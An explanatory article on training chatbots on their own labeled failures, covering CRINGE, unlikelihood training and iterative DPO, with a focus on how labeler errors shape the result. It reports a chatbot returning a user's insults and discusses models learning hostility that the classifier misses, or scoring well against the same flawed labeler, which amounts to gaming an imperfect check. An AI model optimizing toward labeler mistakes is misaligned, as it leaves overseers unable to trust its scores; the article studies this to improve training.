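# Training a Model on Its Own Failures, and What Happens to the Labeler's Errors

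## What does it mean to train a model on its own failures?

A language model is a program that continues text. To make a chatbot, developers first train a language model on a very large body of human writing, then on material that shows it how to answer people. Some of this later material is bad answers, which the training makes less likely. Training a model on its own failures means using bad answers that the model itself wrote. The model replies to a batch of prompts, a labeler marks the poor replies, and further training makes such replies less likely. The labeler can be a person, a trained classifier (also known as a detector), another model acting as judge, or an ordinary program that checks replies against a rule.

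A chatbot that sometimes answers insults with insults is a convenient example. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted theirs. Tencent apologized in January 2026 after a user accused its chatbot Yuanbao of insulting them, according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026). In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.0 five real arguments over parking spaces, one turn at a time, and compared its replies with those of the people in the dispute. As the arguments went on, the model began to return the rudeness. One reply, reprinted by Euronews (2026), reads "you should be fucking ashamed of yourself". Tantucci and Culpeper had asked the model to take part in a quarrel, which differs from a user losing patience with an assistant, and OpenAI told Euronews that the model is no longer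 available. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often users meet such replies today, but it does show that a chatbot trained to be polite could produce them.

*The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that toxic remarks on the internet very often draw toxic replies. A model trained on such conversations learns to reply the same way.

### Why add bad examples at all?

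A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, in the notation that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use, slightly simplified here:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

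Ordinary training adjusts the model so that each token in a text becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. It does this by minimizing −log P for every token. This trains the model to imitate every text, including the retorts in a forum quarrel.

Training a model on polite replies to insults helps stop it from replying nastily, but perhaps less than one would expect. Probabilities sum to one, so making polite replies more likely must make other replies less likely, but the objective doesn't determine which ones. The added probability may come mostly from gibberish and hardly at all from plausible, fluent, nasty replies.

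Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tuned Mistral-7B on the correct answers to 6,615 multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. This made the correct answers more likely, but it did not make the most tempting wrong answers much less likely, and accuracy rose only from 60% to 66%. They then tuned a second version on wrong answers alone and chose, for each test question, the option whose probability under the first version was highest relative to its probability under the second. Accuracy rose to 81%, and most of the gain came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Wrong answers that sounded right helped the most, but even unrelated text used as "wrong answers" raised accuracy to about 70%.

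A few hundred wrong answers can hardly contain the facts needed to answer the test questions. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge and that the negative examples helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, which it had been doing badly. This explanation plausibly applies to a chatbot too, but the size of the gain does not carry over, because their set-up can only choose among given options and cannot easily write text.

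Negative examples have their own weakness, because they don't show the model what to produce instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, use "positive learning" for any part of training that raises the probability of chosen outputs and "negative learning" for any part that lowers it. In its simplest form, negative learning has no target and no natural stopping point, since a log-probability can fall forever. A single such update moves the lost probability to whatever the model already favored. Lowering the probability of "shut up" may therefore make an apology more likely, or a sneer. For this reason, most practical methods combine the two kinds of learning, and two families of these methods will come up repeatedly.

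A preference pair consists of a prompt and two replies, one preferred to the other. The rejected reply is not necessarily bad. The best-known method for training on such pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs whose replies the model does not yet separate well.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the labeler gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One common recipe samples several replies to the same prompt, scores each 0 or 1, and compares each score with their average. A reply that fails when others pass then becomes less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences.

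### The loop

Adolphs and colleagues set out a simple version of the loop for their method, CRINGE. Applied to the rude chatbot, it runs as follows:

1. Train the chatbot on a starting set of replies, some marked good and some bad.
2. Give it the prompts from that set, insults included, and let it write new replies.
3. Have the labeler mark each new reply good or bad.
4. Add the marked replies to the training set.
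5. Train again on the enlarged set, and return to step 2.

A round is one cycle of generating, labeling and training. A self-generated negative is a reply that the current model wrote and the labeler marked bad. Much of the literature calls this an "on-policy negative", where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained.

The training set also includes the replies that the labeler marks good, as examples to imitate, so if the labeler misses an insult, the next round teaches the chatbot to produce it. Every example stays in the set, so a wrong label from the first round is still there in the third. The chatbot writes new replies to the same prompts in each round.

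Reinforcement learning runs much the same cycle, but the model writes fresh replies every few updates instead of one large batch per round, so the failures it trains on are more current. In the recipe above, the chatbot trains only on replies it wrote before that training began, and by the end it may no longer write anything like them.

The alternative is a static set, in which people or other models wrote the bad examples (static negatives) before training started. Developers can inspect such a set once, correct it and reuse it. It can also include behavior that the model would rarely show unprompted, which may be the reason to use one if that behavior is dangerous. The drawback is that the examples may not match what the model does. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used 2,000 prompts to compare the probability that models gave to their own candidate replies with the probability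 they gave to replies from elsewhere. The models' own replies were more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, so much of the effort spent on outside examples may go into suppressing replies that were already unlikely. Zhao and colleagues add that each token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. An early slip can therefore lead to situations that no prepared example covers, and training on prepared examples may never correct what the model does in them.

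The mismatch can also grow. Suppose the static set contains crude insults, and the chatbot stops producing them but becomes sarcastic instead. Tantucci and Culpeper found that ChatGPT often avoided outright insults and was rude by implication, and sarcasm such as "thank you for ruining my day" is a standard form of this. More training on the static set won't correct the sarcasm. The loop can, because the sarcastic replies appear in the next batch, but only if the labeler marks them bad.

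### Who writes, who labels, and does the labeler change?

Training a model on its own failures means that the model wrote the bad examples it trains on. Who or what labels them is a separate choice, so the model doesn't necessarily grade itself. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish the source of the training text from the form of the feedback on it. For example, users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, labeled its replies with a thumbs up or down. In the CRINGE experiments on rudeness, a classifier did the labeling.

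In retrieval, the task of finding passages that answer a query, people wrote the passages, but the negative examples are often those that the model being trained ranks near the top and that nobody has marked as relevant. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *ARHN* that these pipelines typically do not check whether such a passage actually answers the query. A correct passage can therefore be treated as a negative because nobody marked it as relevant.

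Training methods also differ in whether the labeler changes between rounds. Adolphs and colleagues train their classifier once, on the original examples, and don't update it. Developers could instead retrain it on the chatbot's latest replies, with new human judgments. In some systems the labeler changes without anyone deciding that it should. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic labelers, describes training in which the model's own majority vote is treated as the correct answer, so every update to the model also changes the labeler.

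These choices combine freely, and the combination affects what can go wrong. For example, a self-generated negative is always recent, but the labeler may have judged it by a standard that is years old.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A labeler can mark a good reply bad, which is a false alarm, or a bad reply good, which is a miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the counts for a toxicity classifier on 4,000 online comments, where "harmless" and "toxic" mean what the dataset's own labels record:

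| | Classifier marks it good | Classifier marks it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment | 3,566 (correct) | 118 (false alarms) |
| Toxic comment | 120 (misses) | 196 (correct) |

Precision is the share of items marked bad that are bad, here 196 out of 314, or 62%. Recall is the share of bad items that the labeler marks bad, here 196 out of 316, also 62%. The classifier labels 94% of all comments correctly, but more than a third of those it marks bad are harmless. If these comments were chatbot replies in a training set, more than a third of the negative examples would train the chatbot to avoid something acceptable.

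Current detectors can do much better. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports a detector that catches 93.2% of harmful responses while flagging at most 5% of safe ones, compared with 65.7% for the next best model. But precision also depends on how common bad replies are, so *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, reports it separately for harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If 100 of 1,000 replies are bad, a detector with the Iris figures that flags the full 5% of safe replies catches about 93 bad ones and raises 45 false alarms, for a precision of about two thirds. If only 10 are bad, the same detector catches about nine and raises about 50 false alarms, and its precision drops to about one in six. The training loop is meant to make bad replies rarer, so precision may fall as training proceeds.

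Labelers also differ in which kind of error they make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models as content moderators on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small models and neither would be a sensible choice of labeler now, but they show how each kind of error could affect training. A chatbot trained on Llama's labels would learn to avoid most of what it could harmlessly say, and one trained on OLMo's would get over half of its harmful replies back as examples to imitate. Hu also notes that a test made up only of harmful items would reward a model that flags everything.

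"False alarm" and "miss" are clearer terms than "false positive," which has opposite meanings in neighboring literatures. Safety researchers, as in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), use "false positive" for a safe output that a filter classes as unsafe, which is a false alarm. Gupta and Joshi, and others who study the automatic checking of answers in mathematics and code, use it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which is a miss. The meanings differ because a "positive" is a detection for the safety filter but a pass for the answer checker. In retrieval, Choi and colleagues use "false negative" for a relevant passage that the training data treats as irrelevant, which is also a false alarm.

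Both errors make what training enforces differ from what developers want. The intended standard for the chatbot might be "do not be hostile to the user", while the effective specification, the standard training enforces, is closer to "do not write what the labeler marks bad". The two differ only where the labeler is wrong, and there training follows the label. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze reinforcement learning with a fixed automatic checker and derive conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that what developers can observe during such training is not, in general, enough to reveal the errors the checker accepts.

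The loop targets a model's current failures, which a static dataset cannot do, but only those that the labeler marks as failures. If developers repeat the loop over many rounds, does the model move closer to their standard or to the labeler's mistakes, and what determines the outcome?

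## How does one such method, CRINGE, work and what did it achieve?

CRINGE, short for "contrastive iterative negative generation", suits this question because it is simple and its 2022 paper gives enough detail to see where a labeler's errors would enter. Adolphs and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested it on chatbots with 400 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores don't show what a chatbot can do today. The loss and the loop are still worth studying because newer methods share the features through which a wrong label affects the model.

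### The loss

A model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking exp(score) for each token and dividing it by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, and the gradient of the loss measures how strongly a training step pushes on a particular score.

For every token in a reply labeled bad, the CRINGE loss is

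log(1 + exp(s_neg − s_pos))

Here s_neg is the score of the token in the bad reply, and s_pos is the score of another token the model might have written instead. If s_neg is 2 and s_pos is 1, the loss is about 1.31 and the gradient on the bad token is about 0.73. If training lowers s_neg to −2 while s_pos stays at 1, the loss and the gradient both fall to about 0.05, so the same example moves the model about fifteen times less. The gradient equals the bad token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. Training pushes the alternative token's score up by the same amount as it pushes the bad token's score down.

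A bad example doesn't include a correction, so CRINGE takes the alternative token from the model itself. It looks up the model's five most probable tokens at that position, leaving out the bad one, and draws one at random in proportion to their probabilities. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had used nearly the same loss to stop models from repeating themselves, but there the training text supplies the right next token, and the negatives are words that have just occurred.

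Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that CRINGE assumes a model good enough to offer reasonable alternatives. Suppose a user writes "you're useless" and the chatbot answers "Shut up". At the first position, the alternatives to "Shut" may well include "I" or "Sorry", and the update helps. But after "Shut", a likely alternative to "up" is "your", and the update makes "Shut your mouth" more probable. That does little harm if "Shut" becomes rare. But if the model's five most likely first words all begin hostile replies, the update would only replace one insult with another.

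The label also covers the whole reply, while the loss acts on each token. If the labeler rightly rejects "I'm sorry you're so stupid", training lowers the probability of "I'm sorry" along with the rest. Training on good replies that begin with the same words has to raise it again, which is one reason to use both kinds of example together. The full objective is the ordinary imitation loss on good replies plus α times the CRINGE loss on bad ones. Adolphs and colleagues tried values of α from 0.5 to 5 in the safety and contradiction experiments.

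### How it differs from earlier ways of lowering a probability

The main earlier method was unlikelihood training. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to reduce repetition in models' writing. When one of the paper's models continued a text by always choosing the most probable token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. In one version of the method, the model wrote continuations, a program picked out the repeated phrases, and training made those phrases less likely. This version already trained a model on negatives it had generated itself, with a program as the labeler.

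The unlikelihood loss for a bad token with probability p is −log(1 − p). Its gradient on the bad token's score is p, and training on it raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Jiang and colleagues object that this promotes tokens unrelated to the error. In their tests with GPT-2, repeated four-word sequences fell from 51% of the output to 34% with token-level unlikelihood training and to 0.8% with their contrastive loss, although their method also chose its negative tokens differently.

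A cruder option is to minimize log p itself, the simplest form of negative learning. The three losses differ greatly in how strongly they act to lower a bad token's probability, depending on how probable the token already is. The table assumes that CRINGE has drawn an alternative token whose probability is 0.05.

| Loss | Gradient on the bad token | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
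| log p | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | p | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| CRINGE | p / (p + 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Plain log p pushes down hardest on tokens that already have almost no probability. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this is harmful because the less likely the suppressed output already is, the more the update shifts probability from nearly all other outputs to the model's most likely one. Unlikelihood and CRINGE both avoid this because their gradients shrink as the token becomes unlikely. They differ most in the middle column, where the bad token is one of several plausible choices. There, CRINGE still pushes hard, while unlikelihood pushes only weakly. Open-ended conversation offers many such choices, which may be why CRINGE did better on the safety task below, though no experiment isolates this cause.

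Fading is also common in current methods. DPO's weighting has a similar effect, and Wang and colleagues show that the weighting in NPO, a method for making models unlearn text, does too.

CRINGE pushes hardest against examples the model is still likely to produce, whether or not they are labeled correctly. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) reports that a dialogue safety classifier flagged a chatbot's harmless remark "I'm more of a whiskey guy". If a labeler makes that mistake in the loop and the chatbot often talks about whiskey, the remark gets the same push of 0.73 as an insult with the same scores. The push fades only after the chatbot has largely stopped making the remark. In a static dataset, the same mistake would often have less effect, because the model tends to assign lower probability to outside examples than to its own replies.

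### The loop and its labels

For the safety experiment, Adolphs and colleagues started from a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, trained on Reddit conversations. They trained it further on comments from Wikipedia discussions that people had labeled toxic or not, and on two sets of safe and unsafe dialogue. The chatbot then answered the prompts from its training set, and a classifier labeled the answers. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) had trained that classifier on the same three datasets in an earlier paper, *DIRECTOR*.

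The paper counts the first training run, on the original examples alone, as a round, so its "single iteration" model has not trained on its own replies. The second round is the first to include them, so the two-round results come from only one full cycle of writing, labeling and retraining.

Replies that the classifier marks as bad go into the CRINGE term, and those it marks as good, including the insults it misses, go into the imitation term alongside the human examples.

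The two kinds of error change the model at different speeds. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and an alternative 0.1. If the labeler marks the reply bad, the CRINGE gradient pushes the first token down by 0.89, before multiplying by α. If the labeler marks it good, the imitation gradient pushes the token up by 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. So a false alarm on a likely reply changes the model abruptly, while a miss reinforces what the model already does. Misses may matter more in the long run, because the hostile replies that the labeler catches become rarer, which leaves more probability for the ones it misses.

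### Results

Adolphs and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the chatbot answered toxic Wikipedia comments, and a classifier measured the share of safe replies. In the second, it continued conversations from DECODE, a dataset in which people had marked replies that contradict something said earlier, and another classifier measured the share of replies without a contradiction. The third used a larger chatbot, which had 2.7 billion parameters and could search the internet, and about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each chatbot reply good or bad.

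The other measure in the table, F1, is the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and one a person wrote. It is always low in open conversation because two good replies may share few words. In the first two experiments, F1 is measured on a separate set of friendly small talk to check that the chatbot has not become safe by becoming dull.

| Test-set result | Starting model | Round one | Round two |
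|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to toxic comments classified as safe | 59.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Small-talk F1 of the same model | 15.9 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Replies classified as non-contradictory | 79.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Small-talk F1 of the same model | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Feedback task, familiar topics, F1 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Feedback task, unseen topics, F1 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 17.8 |

Most of CRINGE's improvement came in the first round, from examples that existed before training. On the safety task, the second round removed nearly all the remaining replies that the classifier labeled unsafe. Unlikelihood training on the first-round examples reached 86.7% on the same task. DIRECTOR, a chatbot with a built-in classifier that steers it away from bad tokens as it writes, reached 95.2%, slightly better than one round of CRINGE.

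The second round helped less on the feedback task. F1 fell by 0.6 on unseen topics, which cancelled the gain on familiar ones and left the average over all the evaluation data at 17.8. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the human replies, rose on every part of the data, from 9.5 to 10.8 overall. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitting, or learning its training topics too closely, and say that the decline needs more analysis. F1 measures word overlap, which is a poor guide to quality, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot got worse. Still, this is the only one of the three experiments whose main score did not come from a classifier, and the only one in which the second round brought no overall gain.

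### The labeler as examiner

On the safety task, the same classifier labeled the training replies and produced the 99.9% result. Adolphs and colleagues disclose this and say they used it for scoring to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. For the contradiction task, they name the classifier that scored the results but do not say whether it also labeled the training data.

The overlap makes the score hard to interpret. A chatbot would score close to 100% if it had become polite, but also if it had switched to a kind of rudeness the classifier can't recognize, because the classifier would accept those replies in both training and testing. This problem affects the round-one score of 94.5% somewhat less, because the chatbot had not yet trained on the classifier's labels. But both had learned from the same data, so they may share its gaps.

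Arora and colleagues had reported safety ratings from both the classifier and people. The classifier rated about 90% of DIRECTOR's replies safe, and 61% of an ordinary chatbot's. People judged 150 pairs of replies from the same test and found 107 of DIRECTOR's safe (71%) and 54 of the ordinary chatbot's (36%). The classifier's ratings were therefore right that DIRECTOR was much safer, and about right on the size of the difference, but they overstated the safety of the two chatbots by 19 and 25 percentage points. A sample of 150 is too small to give exact figures, but chance can hardly explain gaps that large. DIRECTOR was trained on the same kind of data as the classifier but not on the classifier's ratings, so the classifier might overstate the safety of a chatbot trained by CRINGE by even more.

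Adolphs and colleagues ran a second automatic check on CRINGE's replies with the Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that played no part in labeling the training data. It rated 77.2% of the starting model's replies safe, 97.5% after one round and 99.9% after two, compared with 100% for DIRECTOR. This counts against the possibility that the second round merely taught the chatbot to get past one classifier, because a different tool should then have found more of the remaining toxicity. They report no human ratings of the replies.

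How reassuring this is depends on what Perspective can detect. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, which supplied the test kit used in CRINGE's check, tested Perspective on 500 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Of the messages Perspective flagged as unsafe, 82% were unsafe, but it caught only 35% of all the unsafe messages. It probably does better on replies to the Wikipedia comments, where the insults are blunter. The results suggest that overt toxicity nearly disappeared, but they leave subtler hostility, such as sarcasm, largely unmeasured.

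Neither tool measures whether a safe reply is a good one. In one printed example, the trained chatbot answers an obscene comment with sympathy and then adds "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." The small-talk test would not reveal evasions like this, because it contains no hostile users. Some developers might accept a chatbot that changes the subject, but the classifier can enforce only something like "do not be hostile", which is a different standard from "respond sensibly to hostility".

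### What caused the second-round gain?

Besides using negatives generated by the chatbot itself, the second round has more data and more training, and it adds replies to imitate as well as replies to avoid. Adolphs and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot would have improved as much by training longer on the old examples or by receiving an equal number of new examples from elsewhere. Self-generated negatives may therefore account for only part of the rise from 94.5% to 99.9%.

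The rejected replies may account for only a small part of the second round's gain. After round one, the classifier accepted 94.5% of the chatbot's replies to toxic test comments. If the training prompts drew similar replies, the second round added about 17 replies to imitate for every one to avoid. Each rejected reply can still have a strong effect, since the model is likely to produce it, but much of the gain could come from the chatbot imitating its own accepted replies.

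*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Meta, offers a partial comparison of training with and without negatives. The researchers used replies that BlenderBot 3 had given to the public, labeled by a reward model. They trained one version of a 3-billion-parameter chatbot to imitate the accepted replies, and another to also avoid the rejected ones. The same reward model scored the two versions almost equally, at 90.3% and 90.4%, but the negatives seem to have helped somewhat, since overlap with expert-written replies was 17.5 with them and 16.6 without.

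### Later rounds with human ratings

Xu and colleagues also added the human evaluation that the first paper lacked. They ran three rounds of CRINGE on a chatbot with 175 billion parameters and asked paid raters to judge its replies in a sample of 213 real conversations. The raters judged 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds. This is better evidence that repeated rounds can bring a chatbot closer to what people want, because people did the scoring instead of the labeler.

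However, the labeler also changed after the first round. Xu and colleagues read through errors and found that the reward model failed to flag some poor replies, such as ones with repeated phrases or faulty punctuation. From the second round on, they added rules to catch these and used only labels to which the reward model gave a probability above 80%. The share of nonsensical replies rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in the first round and fell to 2.5% by the third, which fits this account, although the initial rise is small enough to be noise. The later gains therefore come from both repetition and a better labeler. Without the repairs, the second round would have taught the chatbot to imitate some of the poor replies the researchers had just found.

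Human labels alone would not have solved the problem. Of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, paid raters judged 46% to be good. Users supplied about four times as many labels as the raters, but a reward model trained only on users' labels matched the raters' unanimous verdicts on 80.7% of test messages, compared with 88.8% for one trained on raters' labels. Xu and colleagues trained their labeler, a reward model, on both sets of labels and on existing safety data.

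Safety proved harder to improve than general quality. In the most hostile conversations, the 3-billion-parameter chatbot gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before CRINGE training on the reward model's labels, and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. The reward model scored replies on many things besides safety, and it may have accepted some unsafe replies, which the chatbot would then have been trained to imitate. They did not test the second explanation directly.

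They then had a separate safety classifier pick out unsafe replies and added these as further negatives. Safety in the hostile conversations returned to 64.8%, but the reward model's score fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and the chatbot often became incoherent because it had learned what to avoid in such conversations but not what to write instead. They fixed this by adding a polite change of subject as a good reply to unsafe prompts and a bad reply to safe ones. Safety in the most hostile conversations then reached 99.6%, and the reward model's score returned to 90.4%. These safety figures came from the same classifier that had picked out the unsafe training examples.

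## Do self-generated failures teach more than a fixed set of bad examples?

CRINGE's results do not show how much the self-generated negatives contributed, but later studies compare self-generated data with fixed sets more directly. They find that a model often learns more from its own output than from a fixed set, mainly once the model is already fairly good. Much of the advantage seems to come from better accepted answers and a better labeler, and less from the failures themselves.

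### Arguments for each kind

The main argument for self-generated negatives is that they change with the model, while a fixed set becomes outdated. If the prompts resemble real ones, a new fault also appears in fresh samples about as often as users would encounter it.

For the same reason, fresh samples seldom include rare behavior. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 replies has about a 60% chance of containing none. A static set can contain as many examples of it as developers want to write. A static set also needs careful labeling only once, whereas each new batch of samples needs new labels, usually from an automatic labeler because people are too slow and expensive.

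A weak model's samples may also include nothing worth imitating. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO does not raise the probability of an excellent answer if that answer never appears in the training comparisons. The result is too strong if taken literally, because real networks generalize between similar answers. But it suggests why a model trained only on comparisons of its own poor answers might improve slowly, and why a set that includes better models' answers might help it more.

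### Two rounds in four orders

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* makes the most direct comparison. It uses two rounds of DPO, each with either fixed or self-generated answers, and tests all four possible orders. In rounds with fixed answers, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models had answered about 60,000 prompts. In rounds with self-generated answers, the model in training wrote two new answers to each of the same prompts. A small preference model called PairRM picked the better answer in every pair from either source, and training went through the data once per round. All four orders therefore had the same prompts, number of pairs, labeler and number of rounds.

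The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4's, in percent. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Before training | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then own | Own, then fixed | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
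| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, gained more from its own answers than from the fixed pairs at every step. Zephyr, which had only learned to imitate good conversations, did best with a round on the fixed pairs followed by a round on its own answers. After one round, it reached 13.7% with its own answers and 20.8% with the fixed pairs. The three weakest models did slightly better on the fixed pairs each time, but a one-point difference between scores this low could be chance.

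The researchers explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. At first a model needs varied examples, because its own answers are rarely good enough to show what the labeler prefers. Later it needs high-quality examples, and by then its own answers tend to be better than those in the fixed set.

They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3 had written, which were better and less varied than the fixed UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did (5.6) and far less than the fixed pairs did (12.7). After a first round on the fixed pairs, more training on them added 3.0 points, while Llama-3's answers added 8.6, much of the 12.5 that Zephyr's own added. Without the correction for length, the two models' answers led to nearly equal scores, 37.0% and 36.9%. The match between the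 examples and the model's current behavior therefore accounts for a few points at most.

The researchers also propose a rule for choosing the source. Before each round, the labeler compares a sample of the model's own answers with the fixed ones, and training uses whichever wins more often. The rule picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases behind the table, though several were close to ties. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's answers then beat the fixed ones 58% of the time, but it still improved more from the fixed pairs. The researchers note that the rule depends on the labeler. If PairRM has a bias that people do not share, the rule will switch a model to its own answers once PairRM prefers them, whether or not people would.

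The experiment has two limits as a test of self-generated failures. Changing the source replaced the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones, so the gains may have little to do with failures. The second round on fixed data also appears to reuse the answers from the first, while a second round on the model's own answers brings new ones, which would put two fixed rounds at a disadvantage.

The pattern largely held when the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another method that trains on preference pairs. One large exception was Llama-3, whose score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it trained on its own answers after a fixed round. The researchers call this a collapse and suggest that a difference between the two methods caused it, but they did not establish the cause.

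### Do the bad answers matter, or the good ones?

Pan and colleagues varied the preferred and rejected answers in a pair separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five answers that a reward model had ranked. Before this training, the model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval.

The choice of preferred answer affected the score much more than the choice of rejected answer. When the best answer was always preferred, the score was 33.6% with the second-best answer as the reject and 36.5% with the worst. When the worst answer was always the reject, the score rose from 25.8% with the second-worst answer preferred to 36.5% with the best. The result was similar on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, where the score varied by 1.7 points across rejected answers and 5.7 points across preferred ones.

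They then kept the best answers as the preferred ones and let the current model write every rejected answer during training. The preferred answers are the same as before, so this comes close to isolating the effect of where the rejected answers come from.

| AlpacaEval score, best answers preferred | 41,600 prompts | 4,603 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers from the fixed set | 33.6–36.5% | 19.2–20.9% |
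| Rejected answers from the current model | 37.6% | 19.0% |
| No rejected answers, imitation only | 35.8% | 18.7% |

Self-generated negatives did slightly better than fixed negatives on the larger dataset and slightly worse on the smaller one. On four other benchmarks, covering general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and math, they did as well as the fixed negatives or slightly worse. Pan and colleagues designed the experiment to compare self-generated negatives with imitation, so the training settings may not exactly match those of the fixed-set runs. Still, the results give no sign that negatives work much better just because the model wrote them.

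However, no labeler judged the model's answers in this experiment. Each one counted as bad simply because the model had written it, even if it was excellent. Pan and colleagues show mathematically why this teaches so little. When β, a constant in the DPO loss, is small, as it usually is, the average training step is approximately

(β/2) × (average push toward the preferred answers − average push toward the model's own answers)

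plus a weak pull toward the model's starting point. The second average is zero. To see why, suppose a model begins its reply with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Shut" 30% of the time, and training pushes down whichever word it happens to write. Using plain log p, each "Sorry" lowers that word's score by 0.3, and each "Shut" raises the score of "Sorry" by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Only the push toward the preferred answers remains, which is ordinary imitation.

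In this setting, a model's own answers carry no information about what to avoid until a labeler rejects some and accepts others. The model therefore learns whatever distinguishes the rejected answers from the accepted ones, including any mistakes the labeler makes in separating them.

A further experiment suggests that selected failures do help. Pan and colleagues had the model write several answers to a prompt, then selected rejects from them to mix into the fixed data. When these rejects made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change among the fixed rejects had produced. At 20%, the score was 39.2%. The math score also rose, from 80.8% to 82.2%, but truthfulness fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. When the preferred answers were poor, the 10% mix raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.9 points. The researchers did not try larger shares because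 earlier work had found that too much self-generated data can make training unstable.

### How much of the gain depends on the labeler?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that a better labeler accounts for part of the gain from repeated rounds, as expected if the labeler's choices carry the information.

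The experiment compared ordinary DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs with three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the chatbot writes new answers each round. Both versions started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot and the same 4,700 prompts with labeled pairs. The iterative version first trained a separate preference model on those pairs. In each round, the chatbot then wrote eight answers to each of a third of the prompts, the preference model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the chatbot on those two. Both versions used the same total number of prompts, but the iterative version could pick its pairs from eight candidates and took almost three times as long to train.

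A larger reward model, which had labeled the original pairs but not the new answers, scored the results. The score is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the dataset. The researchers also repeated the experiment after randomly flipping some of the original labels.

| Original labels flipped | Fixed pairs | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
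|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

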